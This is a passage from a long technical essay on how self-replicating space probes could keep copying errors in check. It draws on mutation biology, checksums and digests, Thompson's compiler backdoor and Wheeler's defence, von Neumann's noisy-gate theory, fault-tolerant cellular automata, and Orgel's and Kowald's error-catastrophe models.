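Nearly all the energy used in proofreading goes into rejecting correct molecules. For every 100 isoleucine molecules that pass the first test, about one valine also passes. The second test then discards 33 of the isoleucines and, almost always, the valine.

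### The drift barrier

If removing errors takes so few resources, cells could presumably copy DNA more accurately than they do. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis explains why they don't. Natural selection can preserve an improvement only if its benefit is large enough to outweigh the effects of chance, and each improvement in accuracy leaves fewer errors for the next one to prevent.

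If each bacterium in a population acquires U harmful mutations per division on average, a variant that halves this number gives its descendants an advantage of about U/2. In a population of N breeding individuals, random differences in survival outweigh any advantage much smaller than 1/N. Selection therefore stops favouring greater accuracy once U/2 falls to about 1/N. An advantage of one in a million would be too small for selection to act on among 100,000 bacteria, but not among 100 million. Most random changes to a copying enzyme make it worse, so accuracy also tends to decline until selection can act on it again. Selection stops improving accuracy sooner in species that reproduce sexually, because genetic mixing soon separates the gene for the better enzyme from the DNA it copied more accurately.

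The hypothesis predicts that species with larger populations copy their DNA more accurately per generation. *E. coli*, which has enormous populations, makes about one mistake in 1,000 generations, or 2 per 10 billion base pairs. Ellery and Eiben give a rate for human DNA of about one in 100 million, which is about 50 times higher. This comparison is weak evidence because the two species are so different and a human generation contains many cell divisions.

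*The Rate and Spectrum of Spontaneous Mutations in Mycobacterium smegmatis* infers that this bacterium, which lacks mismatch repair, must have some other mechanism that makes up for it. We would expect this if selection acts on the total error rate rather than on each stage of copying and checking separately. It also suggests that the other stages could be more accurate in species that have mismatch repair.

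Energy and speed may still limit copying accuracy. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* argues that enzymes have to trade accuracy against speed and energy only when they work close to the limits of their reaction rates, but it also finds that real proofreading systems have evolved quite near those limits.

### Does digital copying escape the limit?

Ellery argues that the energy needed for physical repair limits the accuracy of living things, while repairing a digital memory involves only flipping bits. If so, a builder could reduce copying errors as far as they wanted, and replicators would not have to evolve.

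The energy comparison favours the cell. An ordinary memory chip uses several trillionths of a joule to read one bit, about as much as tens of millions of ATP molecules release. But a replicator has far more energy available. At that rate, reading a petabyte takes about 40 kilojoules, the energy in a few grams of sugar. A machine that smelts asteroids could read its whole description a thousand times per copy with a negligible share of its energy.

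A more important advantage of digital copying is that its errors remain detectable. If a cell doesn't repair a mismatch before it next divides, one of its descendants will have the wrong base on one strand and that base's normal partner on the other. Repair proteins can't detect the change after that, because the pair is ordinary DNA. An error-correcting code, by contrast, makes almost every possible string of bits invalid. In the Reed-Solomon code used on spacecraft, only one in 2²⁵⁶ possible 255-byte blocks is valid, so a machine that reads a damaged block a thousand years later can still detect the damage and, if there isn't too much, reverse it. Ellery and Eiben mention proposals that the non-coding parts of DNA also contain check symbols, but nobody has shown a cell using them to restore a mutated gene.

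The builder can also choose an error rate in advance instead of waiting for selection to reach it. The drift barrier does not limit the original design, but it still applies to the machines that descend from it. Suppose the builder includes five layers of checking when two would be enough. A machine that loses one layer reproduces about as well as before, so selection does not remove it, and its descendants may lose another. The instructions for checking therefore need the same protection as the rest of the description.

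Ellery's conclusion holds for the stored description, though mainly for reasons other than the resources repair requires. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* goes further and claims that protecting the description eliminates the cumulative error catastrophe that Kowald predicted. But Kowald's machines fail because they build inaccurately, and *Technosignatures* treats manufacturing accuracy as a separate problem that requires precise measurement and calibration.

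### Checksums and digests

A machine can check a copy against the original without holding both in full, by computing a short value, called a checksum, from each and comparing the two. The simplest checksum is a sum. If a description consists of the numbers 10, 40 and 7, its checksum is 57. If the 10 turns into 26, the sum becomes 73, and the machine can detect that something has changed, though not what. But if the 40 also turns into 24, the sum is 57 again and the machine misses both errors.

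Better checksums mix the numbers more thoroughly, but a short one will sometimes match a damaged copy by chance. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a random change has a one in 4.3 billion chance of leaving it the same. If all 424 billion machines in Ellery's count received a damaged copy, about 100 of those copies would pass the check.

A cryptographic digest is a longer value from a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that changing one bit of the description changes about half the bits of the result. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, which allows about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ values. If its output behaves like a random number, the chance that a damaged copy passes is

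2⁻²⁵⁶ ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻⁷⁸

Even if all 424 billion copies were faulty, the chance that any of them would pass is about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁶. For the runaway population of 10⁴⁷ probes, it is about 10⁻³⁰. Every copy has to match the same original, so the weaker guarantee that cryptographers often quote for digests does not apply. That guarantee covers matches between any two items in a large collection, which are much more likely than a match with one item chosen in advance. The methods cryptographers have used to break older digest functions require choosing the change deliberately, whereas radiation flips bits at random.

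The machine must check each copy against the digest that the builders computed before launch. If it computed a new digest from its own memory each time, an error in that memory would change the digest too, and every later copy with the error would pass. The original digest is only 32 bytes, so a machine could store a thousand copies of it in 32 kilobytes. Damage to the digest alone would do little harm, because the machine would reject a good copy rather than accept a bad one.

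A digest cannot repair errors, so it works best alongside an error-correcting code, which fixes the common ones. When a block has more errors than the code can handle, the decoder may turn it into the wrong valid word, and the digest then catches the mistake. The check is also meant to make changes to the description fatal. Ellery and Eiben suggest that engineers could design replicators in which every mutation causes a breakdown, and a machine that never starts an offspring whose digest doesn't match comes close to that.

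### Which error rate to aim for

Ellery and Eiben write that the typical allowance in spacecraft communications is one wrong bit in a million, and that one in a billion is routinely achievable. For replicators they want one in 10¹⁵, which they convert to a rate of one in a billion per machine, given a limit of a million machines.

They note that the target error rate should depend on the length of the description. A one-gigabyte description has 8 billion bits. At one error in 10¹⁵ bits, about 8 machines in a million would have a faulty copy, which is more than 3 million machines in a population of 424 billion. To keep the risk of any error in that population to 1%, the rate would have to be about 3 errors in 10²⁴ bits.

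The nested spacecraft codes that Ellery and Eiben describe can reach that. If the inner code leaves one byte in a thousand wrong, and these errors are independent, the outer Reed-Solomon code fails about once in 10²⁵ blocks. A gigabyte fills about 4.5 million blocks, so the chance of any failure in all 424 billion copies is about one in 5 million. But if the inner code leaves one byte in a hundred wrong, about one copy in 160 will be faulty.

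Ellery suggests adding further layers of coding for the most critical instructions, such as the number of offspring. Ellery and Eiben point to a possible parallel in HOX genes, which lay out an animal's body from head to tail and have changed little in 540 million years. Selection is a simpler explanation for this stability than the proposed nested codes, since an embryo with a badly altered body plan usually dies.

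The two authors were more cautious in 2019 than Ellery is in later work. They called evolutionary divergence in a growing population apparently inevitable, and offered as one possible reading that codes slow evolution without halting it. Based on the numbers above, codes could slow it enough that random storage errors would no longer matter. The remaining risk lies in the equipment that does the copying and checking.

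### When the checker fails

Suppose one copy in a thousand comes out wrong, and the circuit that compares digests has a one in a billion chance of wrongly reporting a match. On average, one copy in a trillion will then be both wrong and accepted. Over 424 billion copies, the chance that at least one faulty copy is accepted is about one in three. The digest's error rate of 10⁻⁷⁷ is too small to affect this result.

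A second checker with the same error rate would reduce the risk to less than one in a billion if the two fail independently. A circuit stuck on "match" is also hard to spot, because nearly all copies are good and a working circuit would give the same result. The machine can expose this fault by deliberately damaging a spare copy before each real check and confirming that the checker rejects it.

Bacteria can survive losing part of the system that checks their DNA copies, and they pass the defect on. Jago, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Extended sequence context shapes mutational bias in Escherichia coli*, found that strains without mismatch repair mutate about 120 times as fast as normal ones, and strains without proofreading about 4,000 times as fast. In a replicator, a digest of the whole description would catch the equivalent change, because the description includes the instructions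 for building the checker, but it would miss a fault that exists only in the working machinery.

Thompson (1984) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how such a fault can pass from one generation to the next. His example was a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into the executable code a computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version can translate the next.

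Thompson began with a harmless case, adding a new symbol to his compiler for the character whose numerical code is 11. He wrote that number into the source code, compiled it, and then replaced the number with the symbol. The new compiler could already translate the symbol, so it could compile the revised source. From then on the number appeared nowhere in the source code, yet each compiler passed it on to the next.

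He then did the same with a hidden flaw. He altered a compiler so that it inserted a backdoor into the program that checks users' passwords, and copied both alterations into any new compiler it compiled. He could then delete every trace from the source code, so that anyone who inspected it would find nothing wrong, but each new compiler would still contain the flaw. Thompson noted that this works with any program that handles other programs, and even with the microcode inside a processor, where the flaw would be almost impossible to find.

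A replicator could inherit an error in the same way. Suppose its description limits mining to asteroids up to 10 kilometres across, and a compiler turns that description into working code. The compiler's source code no longer defines a kilometre, so the definition exists only in the working compiler. If a fault doubles that value in one parent, the parent will build the wrong value into its offspring's compiler, and so will every later generation. Their descriptions will all match the builders' digest, but they will mine asteroids up to 20 kilometres across.

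A random fault would rarely act like Thompson's deliberate flaw, because it would have to detect a compiler and insert itself in the right place. But the kilometre error requires only one wrong number that isn't in the source code. A builder can prevent this kind of error by writing every such value into the description, so that the digest covers it.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, offers a test for faults that remain. It uses a second compiler that other people built independently:

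1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result will differ from the suspect program bit by bit, because the two compilers produce different machine code, but it should behave as the source code prescribes.
2. Use that result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new program with the suspect one.

If the suspect compiler was sound and had compiled itself, both programs come from the same source code by the same rules, so they should be identical. A hidden flaw would show up as a difference. Wheeler concludes that if the two match bit for bit, and certain other assumptions hold, the executable corresponds to its source code. For example, compiling must give the same output every time, and the second compiler must not contain the same flaw. Wheeler presents a formal proof and demonstrates the method on three compilers, including the widely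 used GCC.

All of a probe's descendants inherit its software, so they could not find an independent compiler later. The builders would have to send two, and each machine would have to pass on both. The test would then reveal a fault in either compiler, unless both had the same fault. It would not show which compiler was wrong, so a machine that had to repair itself would need a third. It also would not reveal a mistake in the source code, because both compilers would translate the mistake faithfully.

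Evron (2009) remarked on a security mailing list that the problem of trust extends beyond the compiler, and that people eventually have to take something on faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can be redefined to include other parts of the system. A probe could therefore extend the test to its operating system, and to its processors if it carried two independent designs. If both compilers ran on the same processor, an arithmetic fault could put the same error into both programs, and they would still match.

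## Computing correctly with parts that fail

Every safeguard described so far, from the majority vote to the digest, runs on circuits that can themselves fail. An arithmetic fault that causes errors in two compilers at once is one example. Von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) showed that a machine can still compute as accurately as its builder likes if each part fails rarely enough.

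He treated a machine as a network of gates, each of which turns a few input bits into one output bit. Every gate gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of everything else.

His first example was a gate that stores a bit by feeding its output back into itself. If ρₛ is the chance that the bit is still right after s cycles, then

ρₛ₊₁ = (1 − ε)ρₛ + ε(1 − ρₛ), which gives ρₛ = ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ

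for a bit that starts out right. Suppose the gate fails once in a billion cycles and runs a billion cycles a second. After one second the bit is right with a probability of 57%, and after ten seconds it is no better than a coin toss.

### Voting with faulty voters

The obvious remedy is to run three copies of the circuit and take a majority vote, but the gate that counts the votes also fails with probability ε. If each of its three inputs is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the vote goes wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, as with triple repetition. The output is wrong if the vote goes wrong and the gate works, or if the vote goes right and the gate fails. Adding the two cases gives

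η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

A builder can feed the outputs of three such gates into another majority gate and repeat this for as many rounds as needed. The table starts with inputs that are wrong 20% of the time.

| Rounds of voting | Output errors if gates fail 5% of the time | Output errors if gates fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 14.4% | 26.2% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 30.2% |
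| 3 | 7.5% | 33.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 38.8% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 43.0% |
| Unlimited | 5.9% | 50% |

With the better gates, errors settle at a level where each vote removes as many as the gates add. Setting η′ = η gives that level:

η₀ = ½(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε)))

The square root exists only if ε is at most 1/6. At 1/6 or above, the gates add errors faster than voting removes them, and the output eventually carries no information.

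A machine also has to compute, and when it does, the inputs to a gate are no longer three copies of the same bit. One wrong input may be enough to make the output wrong, so errors add up instead of being outvoted. Von Neumann alternated steps of computing with steps of voting, and his proof required gates to fail less than 0.73% of the time. The design also tripled the number of gates with each step. A calculation 160 steps long would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, which he estimated was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

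### Bundles of wires

His second design, called multiplexing, replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires that all carry the same bit when nothing goes wrong. If at least 93% of the wires carry a 1, the bundle counts as a 1. If at most 7% do, it counts as a 0, and anything in between is a malfunction. Each operation has three stages:

1. N copies of the gate do the computing, each taking one wire from each input bundle. If 7% of the wires in each of two bundles are wrong, about 14% of the output wires may be wrong.
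2. A fixed but random-looking rearrangement shuffles the wires, so that wires with a common fault do not meet again at the same gate.
3. N majority gates each take three wires from the shuffled bundle and vote. This restoring stage reduces 14% of wrong wires to 5.3%. If the gates fail once in 200 operations, their own mistakes bring the total to 5.8%, which is back under the limit.

Von Neumann did the full calculation for NAND gates, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Any circuit can be built from them. The method works if they fail less than 1.07% of the time. For gates that fail 0.5% of the time, the chance that one bundle operation malfunctions falls steeply with the size of the bundle. These are his formula's values as the lectures' modern editor recalculated them:

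| Wires per bundle | Chance of malfunction per operation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 100 |
| 5,000 | 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

No single wire is more reliable than the gate that drives it. If one wire controlled a probe's engine, the engine would still misfire at least once in 200 signals, however large the bundle. The whole bundle therefore has to control the engine, for example through thousands of small valves.

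Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each switching every 5 microseconds. To run for eight hours between errors, it would need a bundle of 14,000 wires in place of each wire and 42,000 gates in place of each gate. He called this impractical for the technology of the time. By the same formula, bundles less than three times as large, with roughly 38,000 wires, would let a machine with a million gates, each switching a billion times a second, run for a billion years with a 1% risk of malfunction. Modern transistors fail far less often than the once in 200 operations assumed in these calculations, so a real machine could use much smaller bundles.

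### The cost of reliability

As with copies, the tolerable risk per gate is inversely proportional to the number of gates, L. In von Neumann's example, every 1,200 extra wires reduce the risk about tenfold, so the bundles need to grow only as the logarithm of L. The reliable circuit then has on the order of L log L gates. Von Neumann's argument for this was heuristic. According to *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* (Pippenger, 1986), Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved the result and gave functions for which no design can do better.

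One such function is parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) found a flaw in the original argument for parity and gave a sound one. Parity matters to a replicator because each check bit of a Hamming code is a parity, so the logarithmic overhead applies to the circuits that protect the description.

Most functions need fewer extra gates. Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, proved that for "almost all" functions the noisy circuit is larger than the noiseless one by only a constant factor. But almost all functions of 100 inputs need roughly 10²⁸ gates even without noise, which is too many to build, so the result is more useful for the many specific functions it also covers.

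Computing reliably with faulty gates takes more time as well as more gates. Pippenger found in 1986 that a computation takes about twice as long if 1.6% of gate operations fail, and that the extra time approaches zero as the gates become more reliable.

### Exact thresholds

Von Neumann's limits of 0.73% and 1.07% apply only to his designs, and a better design might tolerate gates that fail more often. Later mathematicians found exact limits for formulas, circuits in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate. Here, "reliable" means only that, for every function and every set of inputs, the answer is more likely to be right than wrong by some fixed margin.

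Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that the limit for three-input gates is exactly 1/6. They showed that once gates fail that often, no three-input gate preserves a bit better than a majority gate does, and a majority gate cannot preserve it through many layers. A formula that depends on more than 3ᴸ⁻¹ inputs must pass at least one of them through L layers, so a large enough formula always loses an input it needs. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the result to gates with any odd number of inputs, k:

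βₖ = ½ − 2ᵏ⁻² / (k × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2))

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For NAND gates, Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found a limit of (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%.

General circuits, in which one gate can feed many others, are harder to analyse. Evans and Schulman proved in 1999 that these circuits cannot compute reliably once the error rate reaches ½ − 1/(2√k), but the true limit may be lower.

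| Inputs per gate | Exact limit for formulas | Proven ceiling for all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (NAND) | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |

Recent work has not closed the gap. *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation* (2024) still gives the 1999 bound for circuits and notes that much more is known about formulas. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) generalises von Neumann's analysis to majority gates of any size and calculates how many inputs are enough for a chosen level of reliability.

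Another reason to stay well below these limits is that Hajek and Weller's design for error rates just under 1/6 assumes that every gate fails at exactly the stated rate. If some gates may fail less often, their results place the limit only somewhere between 8.4% and 16.7%. More reliable gates can do harm because two errors sometimes cancel, and a design that relies on this can go wrong when one of them doesn't occur.

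### Can a machine with no protected part keep a bit forever?

In von Neumann's model, gates can fail but wires cannot. Gács (1989), in *Self-Correcting Two-Dimensional Arrays*, objects that the shuffled bundles need longer wires as the machine grows, and that the longer a wire is, the closer its output is to a random bit.

A cellular automaton avoids long wires. Like the grid that von Neumann used for his self-copying machine, it consists of identical cells, each of which sets its next state from the states of a few neighbours. Errors can change anything except the rule. Suppose the cells start at all 0s or all 1s, and each has a small chance of an error at each step. The grid keeps its one bit if, at any later time, each cell is still much more likely to be in its starting state than not.

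Local voting fails in a single row of cells. Suppose each cell takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. Errors occasionally produce a block of ten wrong cells. Every vote inside the block returns the wrong value, so only the ends can move, and noise pushes them back and forth at random. The block lasts long enough for others to form. The mathematician Lawrence Gray proved in 1987 that a row of this kind always loses its stored bit.

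Two dimensions help, but simple majority voting is still fragile. If each cell takes the majority value among itself and its four nearest neighbours, a square block of wrong cells does not shrink without noise, because even at a corner three of the five values are wrong. Random errors slowly wear the block away if they are equally likely in both directions. If they favour 1s even slightly, a large block of 1s grows until it covers the grid.

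### Toom's rule

Andrei Toom solved the problem in the 1970s with rules that treat directions unequally. In the best-known rule, each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour (Gács, 2023, *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*).

In a two-by-two square of wrong cells, the north-east cell has correct neighbours to its north and east, so they outvote it and it becomes correct at the first step. The north-west and south-east cells then have correct neighbours to their north and east, so they become correct at the second step, and the south-west cell follows at the third. A ten-by-ten square disappears in 19 steps, because any block fits inside a triangle whose long side moves inwards by one diagonal per step. This speed does not depend on the size of the block, so a little noise can slow the process but not reverse it, even if every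 error favours the same value.

Toom proved that an infinite grid with this rule keeps its bit forever if the error rate is small enough. Simulations suggest that the threshold is about 5% or 6%. The proofs cover only much lower rates. One by Berman and Simon, cited in Gács's 1989 paper, needs an error rate of about one in ten million.

In 1988, Gács and John Reif extended the use of Toom's rule from storing one bit to running a computation. They replaced each cell of a one-dimensional computation with a sheet of cells that all hold the same value. At each step, Toom's rule first corrects errors in every sheet, and then each cell computes with the corresponding cells in the neighbouring sheets. For a computation of S cells and T steps, the number of cells each sheet needs is proportional to log²(ST), so the sheets become only four times as large if ST rises from 10¹² to 10²⁴.

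This machine is three-dimensional, which makes it hard to cool. Correcting an error always releases some heat, so each cell deep inside a solid block would need its own line to bring in energy and carry the heat away. Gács argues that an error-correcting grid can therefore have at most two dimensions.

### A row of cells that simulates a better one

Some one-dimensional automata can keep a bit even if every kind of error is possible. Gács proved this in 1986, disproving a conjecture mathematicians had held for years, and published a fuller version of the proof in 2001.

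His row consists of blocks of neighbouring cells called colonies. Each colony runs a program that makes it behave like one cell of a second, simulated row. The colony stores that cell's state in an error-correcting code and repeats each calculation several times, so the simulated cell makes fewer mistakes than the physical ones. The simulated cells also form colonies, which simulate a third row, and so on without end. A colony corrects a stray error in one of its physical cells. A rarer cluster of errors may wreck a whole colony, but this produces only one faulty cell in the second row, and that cell's colony can correct it in the same way.

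A simple model shows why the levels help. Suppose a colony fails only when two errors occur close together in it, and the error rate at each level is 100 times the square of the rate below it. If physical cells fail once in 10,000 steps, the rates at the next three levels are 10⁻⁶, 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸. If they fail once in 50 steps, the rate doubles from 2% to 4% at the next level and reaches 16% at the one after.

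The hard part is that the boundaries between colonies, and the programs they run, exist only as cell states, so errors can damage them as easily as they damage the data. According to *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata* (2021), a main difficulty is that a long run of errors can produce cells that look like a valid part of the structure. The surrounding cells must then determine which part is genuine. In the 2001 version of *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, Gács treats much of the problem as recovery from a mess of any size and content, and his solution works even if the cells do not share a clock.

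The proof fills more than 200 journal pages, and Gray wrote a separate reader's guide to it. In 2023, Gács still described finding a simpler example as an open challenge, because each cell needs a very large number of possible states.

*Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) calls the process self-regeneration rather than self-replication. The distinction is useful because the automaton renews its own organisation in place and builds no new cells. The paper also describes the automaton as stable against any amount of noise, but Gács's theorem applies only when errors are very rare.

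### Finite machines

All of these theorems about permanent memory require infinitely many cells. In a finite machine where every error is possible, all n cells will eventually go wrong in the same step. If errors are independent and each cell fails with probability ε, that happens with probability εⁿ per step, so the bit survives for at most about (1/ε)ⁿ steps on average. With 100 cells and an error rate of 1%, this limit is 10²⁰⁰ steps.

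Real designs lose the bit sooner, because a block of errors can grow to cover the grid without every cell failing at once. But Gács reports that in finite versions of both Toom's grids and his own rows, the guaranteed lifetime grows exponentially with size. Suppose a grid 20 cells wide keeps its bit for a second, and each additional 10 cells of width multiplies that time by ten. A grid 200 cells wide would then keep it for about 30 billion years. Gács also cites a proof that n memory elements can hold a number of bits proportional to n for an enormous time, so a machine need not use all its cells to store one bit.

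Forethought's claim that digital error correction could preserve information for billions of years can therefore hold even if circuits sometimes fail, provided their errors fit the theorems' assumptions. The claim requires the information to survive only for a finite time.

### What the theorems assume about the hardware

Toom's theorem requires only that any particular set of m errors occur together with probability at most εᵐ, which allows mild dependence between errors but rules out most bursts. The radiation upsets in CERN's particle detector, for example, flipped about 33 bits each. If a burst struck a given group of 33 neighbouring cells only once in a trillion steps, ε would still have to be at least 43%, because 0.43³³ is about one in a trillion, and the rule tolerates only 5% or 6% in simulations. A builder could make each cell larger than a typical burst, so that one burst counts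 as one error, but this does not help against a cause that reaches the whole machine.

Von Neumann acknowledged that a constant, independent error rate was unrealistic, since real failure rates vary from part to part and change with age and surroundings. He also warned that feedback can preserve a machine's errors. If each wire in a bundle feeds back into itself without a shuffle, it becomes a separate memory that keeps its own errors, and the bundle is no more reliable than a single wire.

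The hardest assumption for a probe to satisfy is that faults are temporary. In Gács's model, an error changes a cell's state but not the rule it follows, so the cell works normally at the next step. Gács (1986) expected that many of the same techniques would work for permanent failures, but in 1989 he wrote that nobody had studied them as generally. He also pointed out that a cell built from transistors may not fit the model, because one failed transistor can leave the cell in a state that the rule does not cover. He called his constructions existence proofs and suggested imagining a "computing crystal" whose cells follow the rule by physical law.

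A machine's lifetime no longer grows exponentially with bundle size if its gates fail permanently. Suppose each gate has a 1% chance of dying in any century. After 700 years, about 7% of the gates in every bundle are dead, and after 7,000 years about half are. Larger bundles do not help, because the same share of their gates dies, so the machine has to replace gates as they die.

A replicator can make replacement gates and gives each offspring a complete new set, but the new gates must also be reliable enough. A parent whose gates fail once in 200 operations can compute reliably with von Neumann's bundles, but if it builds offspring whose gates fail once in 50, the same design will not work in the offspring at any bundle size.

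## Building accurate machines with imperfect tools

A parent that builds unreliable gates can ruin its offspring even if it copies the description perfectly. The same can happen with any tool. For example, a lathe with a loose bearing cuts a slightly oval bearing for the next lathe, which cuts a worse one for the lathe after that. The machines can get worse over generations even if every copy of the description matches the builders' digest.

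### Ribosomes that make ribosomes

The chemist Leslie Orgel pointed out this danger in living cells in 1963. Cells make proteins with ribosomes, which read a working copy of a gene and join amino acids in the order it specifies. Ribosomes are partly protein, so existing ribosomes make parts for new ones. If a mistake makes a ribosome less accurate, the ribosomes it helps build will contain more mistakes. Orgel feared that this could continue until the cell made no working proteins, even if its genes were intact.

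*Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis* puts the average error rate of ribosomes at one wrong amino acid in 10,000, about 10,000 times the error rate of DNA copying. A bacterial ribosome contains roughly 7,000 amino acids, so about half of all ribosomes contain at least one wrong amino acid. Bacteria have nevertheless survived for billions of years, so most of these mistakes must do little harm.

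The amount of harm determines whether errors build up. Let eₙ be the error rate of the nth generation of ribosomes, a the rate for a perfect ribosome, and b the number of new errors that each inherited error causes. Then

eₙ₊₁ = a + beₙ

If b is less than 1, the error rate settles at a/(1 − b). With b = 0.5, for example, it never rises above twice the rate of a perfect ribosome. If b is 1 or more, the error rate keeps rising. Orgel later accepted that errors could level off, according to *Clonal Selection in Cultured Human Fibroblasts*.

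Hoffmann in 1974 and Kirkwood and Holliday in 1975 modelled the process in more detail. Bedian (1982) summarises this work in *The Possible Role of Assignment Catalysts in the Origin of the Genetic Code*. Above a threshold of accuracy, a cell can go on making correct proteins indefinitely, but if it starts out badly enough, it can still end up in a stable state full of errors.

Whether errors stay rare can depend on the starting error rate. Suppose a ribosome has 100 places where a wrong amino acid makes it faulty. A sound ribosome inserts one wrong amino acid in 10,000. A faulty one gets half of them wrong, but works at a hundredth of the speed. If 1% of the amino acids in the first ribosomes are wrong, the error rate falls and settles at about 2 in 10,000, because sound ribosomes make most of the protein. If 2% are wrong, the rate rises to 3%, 9% and then 50% within three generations. If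 faulty ribosomes worked at three hundredths of normal speed, errors would take over from any starting point.

### Experiments on cells

Orgel's theory, applied to ageing, predicts that old cells make more faulty proteins than young ones. Harley (1979) tested this in cultured human cells from young donors, old donors and people with diseases that cause premature ageing. Harley starved the cells of the amino acid histidine so that their ribosomes would insert wrong amino acids in its place. Cells that had been in culture for a long time made no more faulty protein than fresh ones, and the amount of faulty protein did not predict how long the cells would live.

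*Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity* describes similar results from the 1980s. Human cells made no more errors late in culture than early on, an enzyme from the livers of old rats had normal properties, and ribosomes from old mice misread genes no more often than those from young mice. Some of these tests could have missed errors. A common method separates proteins by size and electric charge, so it does not detect a wrong amino acid that changes neither.

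The best evidence for a stable error level comes from *E. coli*. The biologist Jonathan Gallant and his co-workers gave the bacteria streptomycin, an antibiotic that makes ribosomes less accurate. *Clonal Selection in Cultured Human Fibroblasts* reports that the error rate could settle at 50 times its normal level without the bacteria dying out. The same paper concludes that human cells with few errors divide faster and eventually dominate a culture. Competition can therefore hide a decline in individual cells, and a probe working alone would have no competitors to replace it.

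*Accurate translation is important for longevity* (Ke, Seluanov and Gorbunova, 2018) describes a revival of interest in the subject. Mice with error-prone ribosomes age early, and *Increased fidelity of protein synthesis extends lifespan* reports that more accurate ribosomes lengthen life. Biologists still disagree about whether errors become more common with age. *Error-prone translation as a driver of proteostasis collapse and neurodegeneration* argues that they do, while *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked* notes that many experiments on various organisms have not found an increase. Even if errors rise with age, they could shorten an animal's life without causing the runaway collapse that Orgel feared.

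### Kowald's probes

Kowald applies Orgel's idea to space probes, whose tools also cut, weld and weigh with limited accuracy. He gives each probe a functional status S, which is 1 for a perfect machine and falls by a fixed proportion with each copy:

S(n) = qⁿ

Here n is the generation and q is less than 1. Worse machines also take longer to build a copy, and below a critical status, S_d, they cannot finish one at all. The replication time is

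T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where k sets the overall speed. Kowald assumes that each copy loses 5% of its parent's function, so q = 0.95, and that replication stops at 10%, so S_d = 0.1. He sets k at 425, which makes the first replication take 425/(0.95 − 0.1) = 500 years.

After 10 generations a probe has 60% of its original function and replication takes about 850 years. After 40 generations the figures are 13% and 15,000 years. Status falls below 10% at the 45th generation, since 0.95⁴⁵ is 0.099. Kowald puts the stars 5 light years apart and has the probes fly at a hundredth of the speed of light, so each flight takes 500 years. Adding up the flights and the replication times gives the spread of the probes:

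| Distance from home | Time with decline | Time without decline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 light years | 29,000 years | 20,000 years |
| 200 light years | 143,000 years | 40,000 years |
| 220 light years | 324,000 years | 44,000 years |
| 225 light years | never | 45,000 years |

Replication before the final successful hop, which reaches 220 light years, takes about 91,000 years. Each civilisation would therefore have a small sphere of probes around it, and Kowald suggests this is why none have turned up in our solar system.

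Kowald assumes the decline rather than explaining it. Any value of q below 1 eventually leads to a halt, and Kowald calls this a toy model because too little is known about such machines for a realistic one. The result also depends heavily on the 5% loss per copy. The number of generations before the halt is log S_d / log q, so a loss of 1% would allow about 230 generations and a range of roughly 1,150 light years. If the builders made the decline about 500 times slower, to a loss of one part in 10,000, the probes could make 23,000 copies in a row, more than the 20,000 short hops needed to cross the galaxy. Crossing would take about 66 million years instead of 20 million.

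Kowald's probes would also survive the 24 generations in Ellery's count, with 29% of their function left, but 24 short hops would cover only a tiny part of the galaxy.

### Would builders accept the decline?

Kowald agrees that engineers could avoid the catastrophe, as cells do, but his explanation depends on a separate economic argument that engineers would have no reason to avoid it.

Kowald expects self-replicating probes to develop out of asteroid mining. Once machines can build telescopes and power stations at another star, builders need only add the plans for the probe itself. But distant stars are worth less to the builders, because they pose less of a military threat, each new system adds less to science, and the results take longer to arrive. He guesses that intelligent beings live a few thousand years at most, even if they abolish ageing. A star 200 light years away takes 40,000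 years to reach without any decline.

Accuracy also takes time. A probe that builds very inaccurately can't finish a copy, while a very accurate one needs more checks, more complicated tools and more replacements for rejected parts. Replication is fastest at an accuracy between these extremes, which Kowald claims is too low to prevent decline. Builders might choose slightly higher accuracy to reach more stars, but he argues that it would still be too low.

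Kowald describes this trade-off only qualitatively, so the fastest design could just as well lie above the threshold. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) gives some idea of how much inspection slows production. In its model of a solar-powered 3D-printing plant, rejecting a fifth of the output reduces production from 24.5 to 19.6 tonnes a year, so making the same amount takes 25% longer.

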